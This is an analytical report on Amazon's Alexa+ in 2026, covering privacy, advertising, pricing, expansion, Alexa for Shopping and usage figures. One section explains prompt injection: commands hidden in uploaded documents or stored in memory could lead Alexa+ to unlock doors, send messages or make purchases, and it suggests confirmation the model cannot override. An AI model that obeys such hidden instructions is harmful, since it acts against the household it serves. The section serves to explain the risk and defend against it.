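Amazon has since adopted narrower rules for children. It removes a child's profile after 18 months without activity, unless the parent opts out, and lets parents review and delete recordings. It says it doesn't sell children's personal information for advertising or other purposes. But it uses children's recordings, transcripts and typed requests to train its models, which it says helps Alexa understand how children speak.

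### Memory as a way to sell things

Eadicicco also asked Panay about the criticism that Alexa+ was another way to get people to fill their Amazon carts. Panay's reply about choice covered this too, but his story about the harness somewhat supported the critics, because the assistant responded to a need he mentioned with things to buy from Amazon.

Amazon confirms in the FAQ that it uses interactions with Alexa for advertising. Someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels may later get ads for cleaning products. Customers can turn off ads based on their interests, but they still get other ads and may still get personalized recommendations. The setting doesn't cover ads that Amazon delivers in Amazon Music or on Fire TV, even when people use Alexa to control those services.

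With Alexa+, Amazon may also send relevant details from earlier conversations to other companies that develop skills. In Amazon's example, a customer who has been discussing beaches and snorkeling gear asks a music skill for a vacation playlist, and Alexa passes on both subjects. This might improve the playlist, but few people would expect Amazon to share a conversation about snorkeling gear with a music company.

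Bee connects memory to selling even more directly. Customers can link it to Amazon.com, and Amazon says products they mention in conversation can then appear as recommendations on the Amazon homepage. The link is optional, and some people will find the reminders useful. But recommending products based on a remark to a friend is close to what people have long suspected their phones of doing.

Amazon's reply to concerns about Bee is stronger than Panay's general answer. Bee processes audio in real time and doesn't store it. The device has a light that shows when it is on and a button to turn it off. In January, Amazon added that neither its staff nor Bee's could open a customer's transcripts and summaries unless the customer chose to share them. Linking Bee to Alexa+ or to the shop looks like a choice to share them, so the customers who get the most from Bee may also give up most of this protection.

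The other people in the conversation have less choice, because they depend on the owner to ask their permission. Bee Eclipse prompts its owner to ask everyone on a call each time a recording starts. BGR also found that Bee's privacy notice, as of September 2025, covered voice patterns, health data and location. According to the notice, Bee had not sold personal information in the previous year but had shared limited data with outside advertisers. Senator Amy Klobuchar raised similar privacy concerns about Halo, a 2020 Amazon wristband that analyzed the emotional tone of its wearer's voice. Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023.

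### Hidden instructions in documents

Uploaded documents create a security problem for language models in general. A model receives its instructions and the contents of a document as text in the same prompt, and it can't always tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a file, for instance in white letters on a white page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

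A successful attack on a chatbot that only writes text might spoil a summary, but the same attack could do more harm on Alexa+, which can also unlock doors, send messages and buy things. With a memory, the system could also store a command hidden in a school newsletter and retrieve it weeks later, when nobody would connect the resulting action to the newsletter.

Amazon's safety checks may catch some attacks. The company also limits who can send files by email. According to Amazon's *Manage the Email Address Used for Share with Alexa+*, Alexa recognizes messages from addresses that customers have added to their profiles. This should make it harder for a stranger to send a document directly to a family's assistant, but it offers no protection when a parent forwards the stranger's email, and Amazon encourages parents to forward emails. For actions such as unlocking a door, it would be safer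 to have the customer confirm through software that the language model can't override.

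## General release and use, February to November 2026

On 4 February 2026, Amazon ended the American trial and opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. Many customers already had it, because Amazon had been upgrading Prime members automatically since mid-January, according to Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* (2026). Members who still had the older Alexa could upgrade by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+" or logging in to Alexa.com.

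The release made more difference to people with neither Prime nor an Echo. In January they had to request a place in the trial and wait, but from February they could sign in to Alexa.com and start typing.

### Prices and tiers

Amazon (2026) divided access into three tiers, all of which include the website.

| Tier | Price | What customers get |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ with Prime | Nothing beyond the membership | Unlimited use for the whole household on Alexa devices, Alexa.com and the app |
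| Alexa+ without Prime | $19.99 a month | The same |
| Alexa+ chat | Free | Text chat on Alexa.com and in the app, up to a limit |

Amazon wrote that the limit on the free chat depends on use, but did not give a number of messages.

A subscription to Alexa+ alone costs more than Prime, which includes Alexa+ along with free delivery, films and music. Prime costs $139 a year, according to Dunya News' *Amazon shuffles Alexa leadership following high-end tablet release* (2026), a Reuters story. Twelve months of Alexa+ alone cost $239.88, about $101 more. A subscriber has paid more than the yearly price of Prime by the seventh month.

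Few people who do this calculation will subscribe for long, and Amazon probably doesn't expect them to. The price is more useful for making Prime attractive, since a membership that includes $240 worth of Alexa+ looks like a better deal than one that includes a free assistant.

Amazon had tried other ways to make Alexa profitable. According to *Amazon launches premium Alexa tablets to take on Apple and Samsung* (Herrera, 2026), the company first sold Echo speakers too cheaply to profit from them, hoping that their owners would spend more elsewhere at Amazon, but they didn't spend enough. When it became clear that Alexa+ could not make a profit on its own, Amazon tied it to Prime. Reuters says Alexa has consistently lost money since 2014.

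Large language models make the problem harder because every request to one uses expensive computing. A member who chats all evening costs Amazon more than one who sets a timer, though both pay the same $139. This is one reason Amazon was moving requests from Claude to its own cheaper models.

Whether bundling Alexa+ with Prime makes financial sense depends on how many members it keeps. Suppose, hypothetically, that serving each member household costs Amazon $1 a month, or $12 a year. Amazon would roughly recover that cost if one household in twelve renewed its membership only because of Alexa+. At $5 a month, it would need about five in twelve, which is hard to believe for an assistant. A real calculation would also have to include members' purchases and the cost of delivering them, but the example shows why Amazon cared so much about the cost of each request.

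Amazon could afford to wait for an answer. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) had an operating income of $28.1 billion.

In its July results, Amazon (2026) gave one piece of evidence that the bundle was working. American customers who had tried Alexa+ were signing up for Prime "at a nearly 25% higher rate". If four in every hundred other customers joined Prime, for example, nearly five in every hundred who had tried Alexa+ would have. Amazon didn't give the actual rates or say who it was comparing these customers with.

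Some of those people would have joined anyway, since anyone who tries Amazon's assistant is likely to own an Echo or shop at Amazon often, and such people are good prospects for Prime. Still, Alexa+ plausibly leads some people to join, because a person who likes the free chat and wants Alexa+ on the kitchen speaker will pay less over a year for Prime than by subscribing to Alexa+ separately.

### What the free chat does for Amazon

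The free chat lets people try Alexa+ at a cost Amazon can control, because Amazon doesn't have to send them a speaker and can limit how much computing they use. It also brings in people who would never have bought an Echo and gets them to sign in to an Amazon account. Amazon uses interactions with Alexa for advertising, so even visitors who never join Prime may be valuable to it.

The free chat is the weakest part of Alexa+, so it gives newcomers a poor basis for judging the service. Those without connected lamps or locks see a text box much like ChatGPT's, but with fewer features.

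Amazon also didn't make clear whether people using the free chat can book reservations or coordinate family calendars. It recommended the chat for quick answers, planning and research, and kept the "full set of capabilities" for Prime members and subscribers. But in the same post it wrote that Alexa+ can help with both tasks however people get access.

### Other countries and Fire TV

In its 29 April results, Amazon (2026) reported that it had expanded Alexa+ to Mexico, the United Kingdom, Italy and Spain. The July results added Germany, Austria, France and Brazil. Neither list mentions Alexa.com, and the fact that Alexa+ is available on speakers in a country doesn't by itself show that people there could also use it in a browser.

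In August, Amazon made Alexa+ free to everyone in the United States with a Fire TV (Rao, 2026, *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*). This was a large exception to the February tiers, although Amazon left it out when it revised its post about them on 1 September. Americans without Prime could now use Alexa+ on a Fire TV for free but still had to pay to use it on an Echo. Amazon probably had a commercial reason to treat televisions differently, since it sells advertising on Fire TV, and an assistant that helps people find something to watch keeps them there.

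Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan on 29 October, 19 months after the first Americans began testing it. It started with a free Early Access version, as it had in the United States, according to *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026), an article on the Japanese mobile phone news site ケータイ Watch. After the trial, Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra with Prime, which is similar to the American tiers.

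Alexa+ acts through other companies, and a partner that is useful in Chicago may not operate in Madrid, so expanding to a new country takes more than translation. In October, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that a new partnership with the travel company eDreams ODIGEO would let people book holidays through Alexa+. Holidays are a demanding test because mistakes can be harder to fix. A reviewer whose dinner Alexa+ booked for the wrong day in 2025 could change the reservation, but changing a family's flights would probably cost her money.

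### Alexa in Amazon's store

In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon combined Rufus and Alexa+ into Alexa for Shopping. This may have been the biggest change to the product that year. Rufus was a separate AI assistant that Amazon had run inside its shopping site and app since before Alexa+ left its trial. It answered questions about products, such as whether a tent would fit four people.

Alexa for Shopping recommends and compares products, shows how a price has changed, and can alert customers when the price drops or buy the product for them automatically. Amazon had added more than 100 capabilities by the end of October, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). American customers could ask it to edit a gift registry, explain a charge or pause a recurring delivery.

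Advertising came with it. Earlier in the year, Amazon had added sponsored products to Rufus, and prompts about particular brands that shoppers could tap. Amazon reported that nearly 20% of shoppers who used one of these prompts continued the conversation about that brand. This supports the suspicion that Alexa is partly a way to sell things, although people expect that in a shop.

Amazon was less welcoming to other companies' assistants, and in September it blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta, from its site. Andy Jassy told analysts on 29 October that few customers were shopping through outside agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to a retailer directly. He expected Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use at Amazon, and said it already has their purchase history, address and payment details. He also said Amazon would probably work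 with general agents in time.

Jassy may be right about the quality of these agents, but Muse's users can't show that he is wrong about Amazon's shop while Amazon blocks Muse from it. Meta says shopping is already the most common use of Muse, which is some evidence against the idea that customers have little interest.

By blocking Muse, Amazon also did what Patel had expected other companies to do to Alexa+. In 2025, he had asked Panay why a delivery company should let Alexa+ stand between it and its customers. The block helps protect Alexa.com because people who want an assistant to fill an Amazon cart have fewer alternatives, however capable other assistants may be.

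### Better reasoning, on televisions first

Amazon made smaller changes to Alexa+ itself early in the year. Customers could choose a personality style for Alexa's responses, and owners of a Kindle Scribe, a writable e-reader, could send their notebooks and documents to Alexa. Sending notes this way removes one of the chores that made Alexa+ harder to use than a Google assistant with access to a person's files, but only for people who keep their notes on a Scribe.

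On 30 September, Amazon announced an upgrade with better reasoning. Rao describes it as the biggest update to Alexa+ so far, but nearly all of it concerned television. People would be able to ask for the Marvel films in story order, or for shows that were nominated for Emmys but didn't win. To answer, Alexa+ would draw on awards, events and cultural references as well as the customer's subscriptions and viewing history. It would also handle follow-up questions and let people return to old conversations, including on an Echo or in the Alexa app.

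The upgrade was due to reach some American Fire TV devices in November, but other countries and the latest Fire TV Stick 4K would not get it until 2027. Amazon also planned to add Alexa+ to the Fire TV phone app, where a customer could share an article about films and get a list of the titles it mentions.

Alexa.com had no option for deeper thinking in January. In Rao's report of the September announcement, Amazon did not promise one, and it first offered better reasoning to people choosing a film.

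### Tablets, speakers and a new head of Alexa

On 8 October, Amazon announced a line of Alexa tablets in three sizes, starting at $229 (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*). The 11-inch model cost $329.99 and the 12-inch Pro $499.99, compared with $154.99 for a 10-inch tablet from Fire, Amazon's older, cheaper line. Herrera points out that the Alexa tablets still cost less than Apple's, and that the market was weak. US tablet shipments had fallen 31.6% in a year.

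One of Amazon's main aims for the tablets was to get people to use Alexa+. Alexa can read what is on the screen and help with it, and customers can talk with it without touching the tablet. A parent with a school's message open in Gmail should therefore be able to ask Alexa about it without forwarding it first.

But the new tablets also run Google's Android with its full app store, whereas Fire tablets steer owners towards Amazon's own services. Owners of the new tablets can install ChatGPT and Gemini alongside Alexa+, so Amazon has accepted the same kind of competition on its own hardware that it already faced in the browser.

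The day after the tablets appeared, Amazon confirmed that Daniel Rausch would leave the Alexa division in November and return in 2027 to another job in devices. Rausch had made many of the January claims about Alexa.com, including that no other AI could match 76% of its uses. Aidan Marcuss, who ran Fire TV, took over. Amazon gave Reuters no further detail, so it is unclear whether the change was related to Alexa+'s performance.

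On 28 October, Amazon (2026) introduced five more devices:

- a new Echo Dot for $99.99, with a built-in hub for smart home devices
- an Echo Studio with a camera for $249.99
- the Echo Time, a bedside clock without a camera
- the Alexa Photo Frame
- the Echo Show 16, with a 16-inch screen and Fire TV built in

The camera on the Echo Studio lets customers show things to Alexa+. In Amazon's examples, a customer holds up a board game and asks for the rules, or shows Alexa a cereal box to reorder it. The new Echo Dot has a chip that runs some AI on the device. Amazon says the chip filters out background noise and detects when someone is talking to Alexa, which is much less than running the whole assistant on the device.

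### What "hundreds of millions" counts

Amazon opened its October announcement by stating that "hundreds of millions of customers are using the new Alexa experiences". It had used nearly the same words in the July results, adding that the number was growing every month. Both times, it left "new Alexa experience" undefined and did not state how recently someone had to have used one to be counted.

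If these are users of Alexa+, as readers might naturally assume, the service would have grown unusually fast. In January, Amazon had counted tens of millions of customers in the trial, or fewer than 100 million. To reach even 200 million by the end of July, Alexa+ would have had to add over 100 million people in less than seven months.

Amazon used a wider phrase than "Alexa+" for the 200 million users, although it had used "Alexa+" for the tens of millions in January. If all 200 million were using Alexa+, Amazon had good reason to use that name again. That many Alexa+ users is still possible, since Amazon was upgrading Prime members automatically and had opened the service in eight more countries.

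Alexa for Shopping offers a simpler explanation for the "hundreds of millions", since its users could account for that figure even if nobody had used Alexa+. Amazon reported in October that more than 400 million customers had used the shopping assistant in the previous 12 months. A year earlier, before the merger, Amazon had counted 250 million Rufus users in 2025.

The wording of the July results also suggests that the hundreds of millions include shoppers. Right after the phrase, Amazon wrote that Alexa was driving momentum for its business and supported this with one figure about Alexa for Shopping and another about Alexa+, so it was evidently treating both as Alexa. Amazon hasn't confirmed that shoppers are included, but this is the most likely reading, and until Amazon rules it out, the number can't be used as a count of people who use Alexa+.

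The 400 million figure is generous because it includes anyone who used the shopping assistant even once in a year, and for at least half of that year the assistant was still called Rufus. Someone who asked Rufus one question in December 2025 and never used it again counts as a user of Alexa for Shopping.

Use of the shopping assistant did grow. In the second quarter, its active users nearly doubled from a year earlier and interactions rose more than fivefold, so the average user interacted with it at least two and a half times as much. By October, Amazon put the growth in interactions at 570%, or nearly seven times the earlier level. But Amazon had also added tappable prompts and more than 100 new functions, each of which gave people more ways to produce an interaction.

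Amazon also reported that American users of Alexa for Shopping spend more per order than other customers, by over 40% in July and 50% in October. This is weak evidence that the assistant makes people spend more, because shoppers are more likely to want advice about a $300 vacuum cleaner than about toothpaste they regularly buy. Expensive orders would therefore involve the assistant more often even if it had no effect on what people bought.

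### What people do with an upgraded Echo

Automatic upgrades make it less informative to say that someone is "using" Alexa+. If a man has asked Alexa to set a timer every evening for six years, he becomes an Alexa+ user when he asks again the night after Amazon upgrades his speaker. The new voice may be the only change he notices.

Such habits probably make up much of the use. Music was still in first place in the August 2025 survey that Eadicicco cited, but the survey came before most Echo owners had Alexa+, so it shows only their earlier habits. Amazon wrote in February that customers continued to rely on Alexa as they always had, while also having longer and more complex conversations.

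Amazon's evidence for the longer conversations was weak. In October it wrote that customers were talking to Alexa "two to three times more", but gave no measurement date or baseline. Rausch had given the same range in January, when everyone with Alexa+ was in the trial, so the October statement may only repeat his figure and add no new evidence. If Amazon did measure again, the result would be impressive, because people who receive an upgrade without asking for it should be less enthusiastic than volunteers.

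Amazon's first-quarter results mention new countries and features but don't give the number of Alexa+ users, and its second-quarter results contain the undefined phrase. Herrera wrote that, as of 8 October, Amazon had not disclosed how many subscribers Alexa+ had. Herrera judged that the leading chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic had overshadowed Alexa+.

### Estimates from outside Amazon

App-tracking data provides a rough check. AppGoblin's *Amazon Alexa* (2026) estimates that the Alexa app has about 14.5 million monthly users on iPhone and about 3.5 million on Android, or about 18 million in all.

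These are a small tracker's estimates, and the ratio between them looks doubtful, since Android phones outnumber iPhones in most of the world. The app also serves people with the older Alexa, who need it to connect a lamp or change a setting, while many people talk to an Echo every day and don't open the app for months. So 18 million could be too high or too low as a count of Alexa+ users. But it suggests that only a minority of Alexa users typed to it on a phone, even if all 18 million app users did.

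The app was also gaining few new users by the standards of chatbots. AppGoblin's estimates for both versions add up to about 2.9 million installations a month. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026), using data from the traffic analysis company Similarweb, gives 4.4 billion downloads of generative AI apps in the year to May 2026, or about 370 million a month. The Alexa app's installations would be less than 1% of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because many Alexa customers had installed the app years before.

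Time spent in apps was even more concentrated. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of time spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026), another firm that tracks apps.

### Visits to Alexa.com, ChatGPT and Gemini

Website visits would be the most direct way to compare Alexa.com with Gemini and ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported, from preliminary data, that Gemini's site passed 2 billion monthly visits for the first time in January 2026, the month Amazon opened Alexa.com to everyone in the trial. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to around 27 or 28%.

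Generative AI websites averaged 9.5 billion visits a month that year. With a share between 53% and 76%, ChatGPT would have averaged roughly 5 to 7 billion.

These visit counts can't be compared directly with Amazon's hundreds of millions of customers, because one person can make many visits. Two billion monthly visits could come from 100 million people who open Gemini 20 times a month, or from 400 million who open it five times. For shopping, Amazon counts anyone who used the assistant at least once in a year, so its total can be large even if most of those customers rarely use it.

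Even among chatbots, the ranking depends on the measure. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, had 15.2% of the market in the app data that Fortune cites, but around 3% in Similarweb's data on websites. Gemini roughly tripled its share of web visits in a year, but its monthly app users in the United States grew by 31%, compared with 87% for ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, which tries to count each person once across app and web, found that ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026.

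Amazon's July results and October announcement do not separate Alexa.com from the rest of Alexa, so they provide no official figure to compare with any of these. Similarweb's shares do allow a rough upper limit of about 5% for Alexa.com. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) lists 53.7% for ChatGPT, 26.7% for Gemini, nearly 8% for Claude, 4% for DeepSeek and around 3% for Grok, which add up to about 95%. The remaining 5% also includes Microsoft's Copilot and the search chatbot Perplexity, each below 2%, and all other services.

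If Similarweb counted Alexa.com among these sites, Alexa.com had at most about a fifth of Gemini's visits, and probably far fewer. Part of the gap would exist because people could use ChatGPT and Gemini in many countries where Alexa+ was not available.

It is also possible that Similarweb didn't count the site at all. The Decoder doesn't name Alexa among the chatbots. Alexa.com's welcome page and sign-in link use Amazon's main web domain, so a company that measures traffic by domain could easily count Alexa+ users as visitors to Amazon's shop.
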